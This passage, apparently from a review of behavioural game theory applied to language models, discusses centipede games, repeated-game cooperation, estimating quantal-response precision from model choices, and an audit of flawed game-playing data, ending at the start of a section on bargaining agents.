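Limited foresight fits best in both experiments, but the evidence that it beats AQRE in the first is weak (one-tailed p = 0.082). AQRE fits the second so badly partly because its players cannot learn from the opponent's loss to the computer. Limited foresight's lead over the version of level-k with random players is also uncertain in the second experiment (p = 0.079). The steep fall in mistakes is better evidence for limited foresight than these overall scores.

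*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) measured how far ahead language models look in a board game by using their written reasoning to reconstruct which moves and replies they had considered. The models looked fewer moves ahead than people did. Models that put more effort into reasoning played better mainly because they considered more candidates for the next move, and much less because they looked further ahead. A model may compute more than it writes down, so its written reasoning could understate how far ahead it looks.

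### A centipede game with two endings

In *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*, Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) designed a six-move centipede game to test whether players respond to a distant ending. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with every pass, and whoever takes gets three quarters of it. If nobody takes, each player gets nothing in one version and 140 points in the other. Player 2 can get 180 points by taking at move 6, so under backward induction player 1 should take at move 1 in both versions.

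The next table shows the two families' predictions for selfish players. In the level-k column, level 0 takes or passes with equal probability. The AQRE columns give the chance of taking at a precision of 0.02 per point.

| Move | Taker gets | Other player gets | Levels that take | AQRE, nothing at the end | AQRE, equal split at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 4 and above | 0.40 | 0.40 |
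| 2 | 60 | 20 | 3 and above | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 90 | 30 | 2 and above | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 120 | 40 | 1 and above | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 150 | 50 | 1 and above | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 180 | 60 | 1 and above | 0.97 | 0.69 |

In the level-k model, a player passes up to some move and takes from then on, so their curve is a step. The ending makes no difference above level 0. Even if player 1 were certain that player 2 would choose the equal split at move 6, they would get only 140 points by passing at move 5, instead of 150 by taking. AQRE predicts a gradual rise instead of a step, and the ending affects its predictions mainly at the last two moves. At both of those moves, a selfish player gets more points by taking, so AQRE predicts a chance of taking above one half at any precision.

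People's choices depended heavily on the ending. With nothing at the end (164 participants), the chance of taking rose by about 0.12 per move, close to the slope in the AQRE column. With an equal split at the end (162 participants), it stayed near 20 percent throughout. If players are selfish, no level above 0 and no precision can produce this flat pattern. Someone who values the other player's points at least half as much as their own would pass at move 6. Saponara and colleagues fitted an evolutionary model in which everyone puts the same weight on the other player's points, and estimated that weight at 0.1 in the first version and 0.4 in the second. Two similar groups of people are unlikely to differ so much in general kindness, so the higher estimate probably reflects the appeal of the equal split. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people resist a tempting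 wrong answer, did not predict how they played.

### Eight language models at six moves

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (October 2026), Saponara, Abels and colleagues gave both versions to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. They turned reasoning off and read the probabilities of "take" and "pass" from the first token of each answer. The models answered separate prompts rather than playing against each other. Each prompt described one of the six moves and stated that both players had passed until then, so a model that would always take at move 2 still had to answer for move 6.

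When the language models received no further instructions, most of their curves were close to zero or one at most moves, and most changed little with the ending.

| Language model | Default choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 31B | Take almost every time at most moves |
| GPT-5.4 | Takes almost every time from move 3 on |
| GPT-5.1 | Always passes if the end is an equal split; otherwise takes much more in the second half |
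| GPT-5.4 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B | Take less at move 4, and at move 6 if the end is an equal split |

GPT-5.4's play from move 3 on matches level 2 or any higher level. GPT-5.1 plays like a low-level player in the version that ends with nothing, but its passes at moves 5 and 6 in the equal-split version fit no selfish player above level 0. AQRE predicts the dip at move 6 in the equal-split version for GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama, but neither level-k nor quantal-response models predict the dip at move 4. Player 2 moves at both points, so these two language models may respond to their assigned role as well as to the payoffs.

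Three language models almost always took, which is closest to backward induction but is also what a player with no foresight would do if it preferred three quarters of the pot to one quarter. Saponara and colleagues also tested the models with questions such as how many points player 2 gets after a given pair of moves. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B had less than a 23 percent chance of answering every question correctly, so they probably did not work backwards from the final payoffs. GPT-5.4 Mini did as badly, and the other five models had more than a 97 percent chance.

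Even a clean step in the curve would not show whether it comes from a player's foresight or its level of reasoning. In Rampal's model, the least far-sighted player values passing at the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs it could still get. In the equal-split version, it passes at the first three moves and takes from move 4 on, exactly like a level-1 player with perfect foresight. The race game separates these two types of player because a level-1 player makes no mistakes there.

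### Telling a language model how much to care

Saponara and colleagues then gave the language models social preferences taken from the human participants. Each prompt listed six choices about dividing points with another person, and told the model either to act in line with them or to predict how someone who had made them would act. These choices determine an angle called Social Value Orientation, where 0 degrees means a person gives no weight to the other's points and larger positive angles mean more weight. One of the most common values among the human participants was 35 degrees. The percentages below are chances of taking, calculated from curves the researchers fitted to all eight language models together.

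| Move | Nothing at the end, 0° | Nothing at the end, 35° | Equal split, 0° | Equal split, 35° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 15% | 31% | 13% |
| 2 | 61% | 38% | 60% | 25% |
| 3 | 79% | 52% | 78% | 37% |
| 4 | 66% | 58% | 58% | 40% |
| 5 | 87% | 77% | 81% | 46% |
| 6 | 90% | 92% | 59% | 34% |

Stronger concern for the other player made taking less likely in every case except move 6 of the version in which passing on that last move leaves both players with no points. A player who cares about the other should take there. The language models therefore responded to the immediate result of the last move, which requires only one step of foresight, and they could do this without writing any reasoning.

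The first column rises roughly as AQRE predicts, but an average over players who each switch from passing to taking at a different move also rises gradually. Since the default curves were mostly all-or-nothing, much of the gradual rise could come from differences between the language models rather than noise within any one of them.

Giving the language models preferences in their instructions brought their play closer to people's. The average gap between the models' and people's chances of taking fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in the version with nothing at the end, and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the equal-split version. The smallest individual gaps were about 0.1. But a player who tossed a coin at every move came closer to people than six of the eight instructed models in the first version, and three of the eight in the second.

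### What happens in a known last round

Researchers can also test foresight by repeating a simultaneous game a fixed number of times. In a public goods game, for example, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. Each player gets back less from their own contribution than they put in, so a selfish player contributes nothing in the last round. If everyone foresees this, contributing in the second-to-last round cannot encourage later cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

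Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran such a game in June 2026 with Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds, and every token put in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each player. In Teo's human comparison data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose at every size, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round.

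Teo then changed the prompt's description of the game's length. The instruction-trained 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another than when the game had exactly ten rounds. Theory predicts a difference in this direction, because full cooperation can be an equilibrium when the chance of another round is at least 50 percent, if players stop contributing after anyone cheats. The smaller models and the versions without instruction training showed no such difference. When Teo announced the final round in the prompt, the largest model still contributed its usual amount at all but one sampling temperature.

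Teo concludes that these models retrieve a fixed level for each kind of game rather than computing one for the particular game. His results are reasonable evidence that the models did not plan for the end of the game, but weak evidence about their levels, since players at every level above 0 should contribute nothing in the last round. The models' level is also unclear from his guessing game, where the largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That guess is level 2 if level-0 players pick 100, but falls short of level 1 if they pick at random.

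In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026), Affonso tested 25 language models on 38 games. Only some of the models collapsed to defection in the last round, contrary to Teo's description. The table shows how often selected models cooperated, averaged over ten-round games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods games.

| Language model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
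|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79% | 63% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 76% | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 74% | 66% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 66% | 54% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 41% | 32% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 57% | 50% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

People usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated less often than that, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10, the last round. Opus had cooperated after 93 percent of its opponents' cooperative moves and after only 5 percent of their defections, so it may have kept cooperating in round 10 with nearly every opponent that had cooperated in round 9. In its written reasoning, Opus mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in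 the last round. Affonso acknowledges that this last-round cooperation could reflect a preference for cooperating or a failure to apply backward induction.

### Why the two studies differ

Size may explain part of the difference, since Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 are more capable than any model Teo ran. But it cannot explain all of it, because the most capable Claude models also kept cooperating. Affonso's language models could write out their reasoning before choosing, while Teo's prompt asked for only an amount. GPT-4.1 was not trained to reason at length and still stopped cooperating in round 10, so last-round defection does not require such training.

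The difference in prompts could matter even more. Affonso's prompts gave the round number, the total number of rounds and the full history. In Teo's example of a final-round prompt, the game has ten rounds and the history covers only two, but the next line announces the final round. A model that gives that contradictory line little weight may still be able to look ahead. The games and opponents differ too, and neither researcher varied these features one at a time. Running Teo's models with Affonso's prompts would show how much the wording contributes.

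The prompt also has to specify when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89 to 95 percent through all 15 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The first version of the paper compared these rates with backward induction, but the revised version withdraws the comparison because the prompts did not include this information.

### From one last round to backward induction

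Defecting in the last round takes much less reasoning than backward induction. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) illustrates the difference with a proof for a game in which one player can give up some payoff to help another. In the last round, helping lowers the player's current payoff and there is no later round to consider, so the player only has to compare two current payoffs. For every earlier round, the proof also relies on the result that players will defect in all later rounds, whatever happens now.

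Gemini 3 Pro took the first of these steps but showed no sign of the second, since it cooperated just as often in round 9 as in round 8. However, Affonso's nine frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro, played only against programs with fixed strategies. One of these was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In Affonso's standard Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Against tit-for-tat, defecting only in round 10 scores 32 points, while cooperating throughout scores 30, as does defecting in both of the last two rounds. Defecting only in round 10 is therefore the best response, and a player who started defecting earlier would have scored less.

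The round in which defection starts could measure a player's level. Suppose level 0 plays tit-for-tat. Level 1 then defects in round 10, level 2 expects this and defects from round 9, and each further level starts one round earlier. If level 0 chooses at random, every higher level defects from the start, because cooperating now cannot influence a random opponent. Two selfish AQRE players would cooperate less than half the time, at the same rate in every round, because play in the last round doesn't depend on what came before. A level-1 player who expects tit-for-tat can therefore produce Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop in cooperation, but neither the model with a random level 0 nor AQRE with selfish players can.

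To see whether cooperation between language models unravels from the last round backward, an experimenter would have to pair them with opponents that also anticipate the end and let them play the whole game many times. GPT-5 Nano played other language models, but it hardly ever cooperated in any round. A player using backward induction would behave this way, but so would one who considers only the current round.

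A model's written reasoning about the end of a game also does not establish whether it looks ahead. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the reasons language models gave for their moves in repeated games with a random end. In one case, an OpenAI model noted that the game had a 75 percent chance of ending after any round, and then cooperated to build trust for later rounds. At those odds, an average of only a third of a round remained.

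A game in which the last contribution sometimes matters can show whether a player considers what that contribution would do or follows a rule about last rounds. In a collective-risk game, players pay into a pool over ten rounds and risk losing what they have kept if the pool misses its target. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), one language model skipped its last payment in 93 percent of cases, equally often whether or not the group still needed the money. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped paying in the last round mostly when the pool had already reached the target, so it seems to have checked what another payment would achieve.

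## What a fitted precision parameter measures in a language model

Researchers estimate λ, the precision in quantal response models, by maximum likelihood. For each possible λ, they calculate how probable the observed choices would have been, and they keep the value that makes them most probable. With two actions, this reduces to a short formula. If one action is worth x more than the other, and the player chooses it in a share f of trials, then

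λ = ln[f / (1 − f)] / x.

A player who chooses between two actions and picks the one worth 50 cents more in 30 out of 40 trials has a λ of (ln 3)/0.5, or about 2.2 per dollar.

To use this formula, the researcher must know the payoffs as the player sees them. If the gap were really $1, the same 30 choices would give a λ of 1.1. Noti ran the calculation in reverse, fixing λ and solving for a hidden payoff, but a single choice frequency isn't enough to solve for both. In a game, x also depends on what the player expects the opponent to do. QRE requires that expectation to be correct, so the researcher can use the opponents' observed choices, but a language model may expect something else. The method also treats the choices as independent. If a model sees its own earlier moves and repeats them, 40 moves may reflect only one decision.

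The estimate breaks down at both extremes, and language models often end up at one or the other. If the player always chooses the better action, the likelihood keeps rising with λ, so there is no finite best value. If the player chooses the better action less than half the time, the formula gives a negative number, so the estimate is set to zero, the value for random choice.

### Twenty-two models in thirteen games

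Jia, Yuan and colleagues made the broadest attempt to fit a quantal response model to language models in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2025). They used a form of truncated QRE in which levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ and a level-k player has precision γk, so level-0 players choose at random and deeper reasoners are more precise. They ran 22 models 30 times on each of 13 games and fitted τ and γ separately for every model and game. They treat τ as the measure of strategic depth and include γ mainly so that noisy choices aren't mistaken for shallow reasoning.

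An earlier version, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (2025), gives the prompts, which told the model to maximize its number in a payoff table and answer with only a row or column. Models without built-in reasoning therefore had to answer immediately. The sampling temperature was 1.

OpenAI's o3-mini had or tied for the highest τ in seven games, o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five. The table shows τ for some of the models and games.

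| Model | Competitive | Competitive, high stakes | Stag hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Sequential | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 4.74 | 4.31 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 2.85 | 4.23 |
| o3-mini | 1.31 | 2.09 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 0.64 | 4.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 0.52 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 1.94 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0.22 | 1.95 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.13 | 0.98 | 3.39 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
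| Granite 3.1, 3B | 1.10 | 1.26 | 3.40 | 3.90 | 1.56 | 2.41 |
| Granite 3.1, 8B | 1.43 | 0.00 | 1.13 | 1.36 | 1.48 | 1.26 |

In several of these games, τ does not measure depth of reasoning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, every level above 0 prefers to defect, so τ mostly reflects how often a model defects. o1's estimated τ of 0.14 implies that it defected at most 57 percent of the time. Granite 3B, one of the smallest models, ranked first because it defected more consistently.

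The data from this game can't determine τ either. The Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetric, so the fitted model predicts a single defection rate for both roles, and many pairs of τ and γ produce the same rate. For example, if a language model defects 80 percent of the time, a τ of 0.92 with a very large γ, a τ of 1.45 with a γ of 1, and a τ of 2.5 with a γ of 0.5 all fit equally well. The reported τ therefore depends on where the numerical search stopped.

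In the stag hunt, both players get 8 if both cooperate, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. The safe action pays 7 or 5, depending on what the other player does. Against a random opponent, cooperating is worth 4 on average and the safe action 6, so a level-1 player chooses the safe action, and so does every higher level. A model that always cooperated because it predicted that a similar partner would too would get a τ of zero. Jia and colleagues say that DeepSeek-R1 excels in cooperative games, but its joint first place in this one probably means that it almost always chose the safe action.

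In the Bayesian game, which is meant to test reasoning under uncertainty, players don't know which of two payoff tables applies, but this makes no difference to their best choice. In both tables, one row is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, and one column is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does. Six of the 22 models have exactly the same τ in the version shown here. They probably gave the same answer every time, in which case τ has no finite best estimate.

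Only one of the 13 games is sequential, and Jia and colleagues analysed only the choice of player 1, who moves first. Under backward induction, player 1 picks the middle row and gets a payoff of 3. The middle row is also best against a player 2 who replies at random, so a high τ here would not establish that a model looked ahead. The estimates imply that o1 chose this row at most 96 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 at most 60 percent and GPT-4o at most 47 percent.

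Jia and colleagues also read the reasoning of the three leading models. In nearly every case, o1's stated approach was to compare the worst outcomes of its options and pick the least bad. That rule requires no belief about how deeply an opponent reasons, yet o1 had a τ of 4.74 in the competitive game. Longer reasoning was not associated with a higher τ, and o1 and DeepSeek-R1 produced their shortest reasoning in the games where they did best.

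The estimates changed a lot with context. Payoffs are roughly doubled in the high-stakes competitive game, which γ should account for, but τ for Granite 8B fell from 1.43 to nearly zero. Asking Claude 3 Opus to reason step by step raised its τ from 1.13 to 4.26 in the competitive game and lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in the stag hunt. For GPT-4o, the same instruction lowered τ in the competitive game from 1.54 to 0.51.

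Jia and colleagues also gave the models personas and report that τ changed with traits such as sex, age and religion. Most of these effects may be due to chance. The earlier version of the paper reports 484 comparisons (22 traits in each of 22 models, without added step-by-step prompts) and marks about 30 as significant at the 5 percent level, where chance alone would produce about 24. The increases for Claude 3 Opus and Granite 3B with a female persona are less likely to be due to chance, because each is more than three times its standard error.

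### A study that audited itself

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), Mateo Pechon-Elkins and Jon Chun rechecked their earlier estimates of λ against the raw transcripts. Their data cover 1,855 games that seven models played in February 2026. The main game is a bluffing game with ten rounds. In each round, both players draw a private value from 1 to 6, claim that value or a higher one, and set a threshold. They challenge the other player's claim if it meets or exceeds their threshold. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and each player earns 1 if the claims tie. Catching a bluff transfers 4 points from the bluffer to the challenger, and challenging an honest claim transfers 2 points from the challenger to the other player.

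The audit found that many recorded moves were defaults filled in by the program running the games. The program allowed 1,024 tokens per reply, and models that reason at length often used them all before answering. It then silently recorded a default move. This affected 99.5 percent of Kimi K2's moves in the bluffing game and 86 percent of GPT-5-mini's. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the default was to defect, and 78 percent of Kimi K2's replies were empty. The first version of the study had given Kimi K2 a λ of 1.10 in that game and described it as timing its defections strategically. In an auction, the default happened to be the equilibrium bid, so Kimi K2 looked like an almost perfect bidder even though it gave hardly any usable answers.

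Five models gave enough real answers in the bluffing game for an estimate of λ. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested how well different rules predicted whether a model would bluff when its value was 3 or less. They fitted the rules to 70 percent of the games and tested them on the rest. The last three columns give the average log-likelihood per decision, where closer to zero is better and a coin toss scores −0.693.

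| Model | λ | Bluff rate | Model's own bluff rate | Equilibrium rate of 2/3 | QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.11 | 11% | −0.363 | −1.020 | −0.693 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 29% | −0.605 | −0.899 | −0.693 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 71% | −0.608 | −0.611 | −0.680 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 63% | −0.650 | −0.644 | −0.691 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 73% | −0.620 | −0.615 | −0.693 |

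For all five models, a single bluff rate per model predicted better than QRE. QRE predicted barely better than a coin toss because λ fell to about zero when the researchers fitted it only to the choice between bluffing and honesty. The larger values of λ in the table come from fitting it to the models' choice among all six possible claims.

The wording of the prompt also affected how often some models bluffed. GPT-4o mini bluffed 8 percent of the time under the original prompt, 67 percent when the rules were written as a formal description, and 65 percent when the prompt gave little more than the payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 58 and 59 percent under all three. The payoffs were the same in every prompt, so no single λ could describe GPT-4o mini in all three conditions. The cause of the change is less clear, because the original prompt was the only one that used the word "bluff"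 and gave an example of one, and also the only one that didn't list the exact claims available in each round.

### How far the audit counts against QRE

The poor predictions are mainly evidence against the payoff formula that Pechon-Elkins and Chun used. The formula started every player with a 40 percent expectation of a challenge and adjusted it after each round by a fixed rule, whereas QRE requires using the opponents' actual behaviour. It also used payoffs from an earlier description of the game, in which a player earned the number claimed and an unchallenged bluff earned 2 more. In the actual game, players never earned the number claimed.

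The next table shows the difference this makes for a player whose value is 2. The formula column uses the starting expectation. The other column gives each claim's average points in the real game against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, leaving out points from the player's own challenges.

| Claim | Formula | Actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | 2.24 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
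| 5 | 2.60 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 3.20 | 0.25 |

In the actual game, every bluff is equally good and slightly better than honesty. The formula scores small bluffs below honesty and a bluff of 6 well above it, partly because it ignores that opponents challenge high claims more often. A λ that measures how strongly choices follow the formula is therefore weak evidence of how strongly they follow the game's real payoffs. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun simulated players who followed the formula with a known λ, their method recovered λ without noticeable bias from 18 games or more, so a shortage of data was not the problem.

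The formula also explains why λ was zero in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The six models with usable data did not choose at random. They cooperated in at least 85 percent of rounds, and GPT-4o mini did so in 99.5 percent. But against an opponent who usually cooperates, defecting scores higher under the formula in most rounds, so a cooperative model appears to choose the worse action. Since λ can't be negative, the estimate stops at zero. The value the formula gives to future cooperation also depends on the number of rounds left, which the prompts did not reveal.

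Claude Haiku 4.5's bluffing rates count against QRE whatever formula a researcher uses. Haiku bluffed 50 percent of the time with a value of 1, 82 percent with a 2 and 88 percent with a 3. In the actual game, a higher honest claim beats more of the opponent's claims, and it earns 2 points whenever the opponent wrongly challenges it. A bluff of 6 earns the same whether the true value is 1 or 3. Bluffing therefore becomes less attractive as the value rises, and there are fewer possible bluffs. A player who follows the logit rule should bluff less often at 3 than at 1, at any precision and with any expectation about the opponent. The points in that round alone can't explain Haiku's choices, which may also have depended on something else, such as its reputation later in the game or a tendency to avoid large lies.

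The single bluff rate also had an easy test, because all the test games had the same payoffs and prompt as the games used for fitting. It can't predict what a model would do if catching a bluff earned 8 points instead of 4, which is the kind of prediction λ is meant to make. Comparing a fit with this rate is still a useful minimum standard. Pechon-Elkins and Chun point out that Jia and colleagues did not compare their fits with a simple rate of this kind, so the differences they found between models could reflect different habits more than different depths of reasoning.

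### Sampling temperature and precision

Sampling temperature and λ are easy to confuse because both control randomness through the same kind of formula. At temperature T, the probability of a token with score z is proportional to exp(z/T), and under the logit rule, the probability of an action with expected payoff u is proportional to exp(λu). If a model answers with one token and its score for each action is a constant c times the action's expected payoff, the two formulas are identical and λ equals c/T. A researcher who sees only the choices therefore can't tell whether a low λ comes from scores that depend weakly on payoffs (a small c) or from a high temperature.

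For example, suppose a model scores an action 2 points higher when it is worth $1 more. At a temperature of 1, the model picks that action 88 percent of the time, which gives a λ of 2. At 0.5, it picks the action 98 percent of the time and λ is 4. At 2, it picks the action 73 percent of the time and λ is 1. The model and its scores are the same in all three cases. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore describe their estimates as valid only at the temperature they used, which was 1. They also ran Haiku at four temperatures from 0.3 to 1, and its bluff rate varied between 50 and 65 percent with no clear trend. With only ten games at each temperature, the test was too small to show whether temperature affects the bluff rate.

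λ is less closely tied to temperature when a model writes out its reasoning. The temperature then affects every word of the reasoning, but once the model has written that it should choose, for example, the top row, its final answer is almost certain. Its choices vary only to the extent that different runs reach different conclusions, so a model can vary its wording a lot and still make the same move every time.

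A model that always reaches the same conclusion can look infinitely precise even if the conclusion is wrong. Suppose Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right. Top pays Row $80 against Left and $10 against Right. Bottom pays Row $10 against Left and $20 against Right. If a model playing Row reasons in every run that it should go for the $80, and so chooses Top 30 times out of 30, the estimate of its precision, λ, depends entirely on what the researcher assumes the model expects Column to do.

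| Assumed chance of Left | Top is worth | Bottom is worth | Best-fitting λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $45.00 | $15.00 | Infinite |
| 1/8 | $18.75 | $18.75 | Every value fits equally |
| 0 | $10.00 | $20.00 | 0 |

If Column always plays Right, the model loses $10 in every game by choosing Top. A researcher who assumes that the model expects a random opponent will still report an infinite λ. One who uses Column's true behaviour will report a λ of zero, although the model is not choosing at random. The model's actual mistake is a wrong belief about Column, which neither estimate measures.

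### Telling precision apart from consistency

In *Do Language Models Mix?* (November 2026), Joshua Foster ran this game with Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. He varied most of the things that matter for separating λ from temperature. He changed the size of the top prize, multiplied all the payoffs by 10 and 100, and asked the same question many times in fresh conversations, with different letters for the actions and in different orders. For Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron, he also compared immediate answers with reasoned ones and varied the temperature of the immediate answers.

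In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, however large its top prize is. When the models reasoned and the top prize was eight times the base prize, as in the example, each of the six chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. QRE correctly predicts that a bigger prize makes Top more common. But if both players have the same λ, logit QRE predicts Top at most about 85 percent of the time, whatever the value of λ. A level-1 player, who expects Column to choose at random, plays Top every time.

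However, the models did not reason like a level-1 player. Foster read a random sample of replies from the versions with a larger top prize. In all 16 Gemma replies and all 12 Qwen replies, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for choosing one action anyway. In one reply, Gemma explained that it had to pick one. A model that can't randomize internally has to turn a mixture of actions into a single action, which will show up in a fitted λ as high precision or as error, depending on the payoffs.

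When Foster gave the models a random number generator, Haiku used it in nearly every game and its play came close to equilibrium. An opponent could no longer make a statistically detectable profit by predicting Haiku's moves. A researcher fitting QRE would find a very high λ, although neither the model nor the payoffs had changed.

Conversely, pooling different prompts can make consistent choices look random. When Row's two possible prizes were equal, Gemma chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 of its reasoned replies. It therefore gave the same answer every time it saw a given prompt. But each action came first in half of the prompts, so Gemma's overall share of Top was exactly 50 percent, as it would be under random choice or an equilibrium mixture. Labels had similar effects on immediate answers. Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was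 labeled Z than when it was labeled W, an effect that a λ that multiplies payoffs cannot represent.

The results from changing the stakes are evidence against a fixed λ per dollar. At a base prize of $100, Qwen's immediate answers as Row favoured Top 67 percent of the time when the top prize was four times as large. If Qwen's expectations about Column stayed the same, a fixed λ would raise that share above 99 percent at a base prize of $1,000. But multiplying the stakes by ten changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. The immediate answers are the better test, because many reasoned answers were already at an extreme and could not change much. The models may respond to the ratio of the payoffs more than to their size, as people did when McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber rescaled their payoffs. The models received no money, and the amounts appeared only in the prompt.

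An experiment could measure λ more cleanly by starting with immediate answers and reading the model's probabilities for the possible answers directly, as Saponara and colleagues did for their centipede games. This removes the randomness of drawing a token. The experimenter would hold the temperature fixed and change one payoff in small steps, so that first one action and then the other is better. Under the logit rule, the log-odds of an action, ln[f / (1 − f)], rise linearly with its payoff advantage, and λ is the slope. The line should cross zero where the two actions are equally good. A model with wrong beliefs could have just as steep a slope but would switch at the wrong payoff, so this design separates imprecision from wrong beliefs. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor would then show whether λ stays the same at higher stakes.

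For a model that reasons before it answers, the probability of the final token is uninformative because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then. The experimenter would have to repeat the full reasoning many times for each set of payoffs, shuffling the labels and the order of the actions. They should analyse variation between runs of one prompt separately from variation between prompts. Even if 30 runs of one prompt all give the same answer, the experimenter can only put a lower bound on precision. They can be 95 percent confident that the model gives that answer at least 90 percent of the time, which means a λ of at least 0.075 per dollar in the example where Top is worth $30 more. The experimenter also needs to set reply limits high enough for the model to finish and record empty replies as missing.

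Neither Jia and colleagues nor Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted AQRE, the sequential version of QRE. AQRE assumes that players allow for later movers' mistakes. An experimenter could test whether a language model does this by pairing it with a program that moves second and errs at a known rate, such as 5, 15 or 30 percent, and telling the model the rate. If AQRE describes the model, each change in the error rate should shift the log-odds of its first move by λ times the resulting change in expected payoff, where λ is the value already estimated from simpler choices.

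## Bargaining and price competition between language-model agents

Companies already use language-model agents to negotiate for them. Walmart, for example, uses agents from Pactum to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*). The other side will accept an offer only if it beats what they expect to get by refusing, so bargaining requires both foresight and beliefs about the opponent.

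### A pie that halves every round

A three-round game in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (Camerer and Johnson, 1993) illustrates the calculation. Player 1 proposes a division of $5.00. If player 2 refuses, the amount shrinks to $2.50 and player 2 makes a proposal. If player 1 refuses that, the amount shrinks to $1.25 and player 1 makes the last proposal. If player 2 refuses that, both get nothing.

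In round 3, player 2 gains nothing by rejecting even a tiny offer, so player 1 can keep the whole $1.25. In round 2, player 2 therefore has to offer player 1 $1.25 and keeps the other $1.25. In round 1, player 1 has to offer player 2 the same amount, so player 2 accepts $1.25 and player 1 keeps $3.75.

People offer a lot more. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) found an average first offer of $2.11 in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*. They also had subjects bargain with a computer program ("robot") after telling them that it would play the equilibrium. The table gives the averages from the 1998 working-paper version.

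| Who received the offer | Average first offer |
|---|---|
| Another subject | $2.11 |
| The robot | $1.84 |
| The robot, after subjects had a lesson in backward induction | $1.22 |

Subjects have no reason to be fair to a robot or to wonder whether it is rational. Replacing the human opponent with a robot lowered the average offer by 27 cents, and the lesson lowered it by another 62 cents. Johnson and colleagues conclude that limited computation explains most of the gap and fairness some of it. In his lecture slides *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, Crawford (2015) puts the split at roughly half and half. The offers fit Johnson and colleagues' conclusion better, although subjects may also have inferred from the lesson which answer the experimenters were hoping for.

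The experimenters also recorded which amounts the subjects looked at. The screen hid the three pies in boxes, which subjects could open one at a time, as often as they liked. Someone who uses backward induction should start with the third box and work back. *Look-Ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul* (Crawford, 2006) summarizes what untrained subjects did when they played each other. They spent 60 to 75 percent of their looking time on the first pie, 20 to 30 percent on the second and 5 to 10 percent on the third, and they mostly moved forward through the boxes. Ten percent never looked at the third pie, so they can't have worked backwards from it. Subjects who looked at the later pies more often made offers slightly closer to equilibrium, but the correlation was weak. After the lesson, which did not cover how to search, subjects opened the boxes in nearly the order that backward induction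 requires.

When trained subjects bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. Subjects who knew the solution didn't necessarily play it against someone who might not know it.

### What the two families predict

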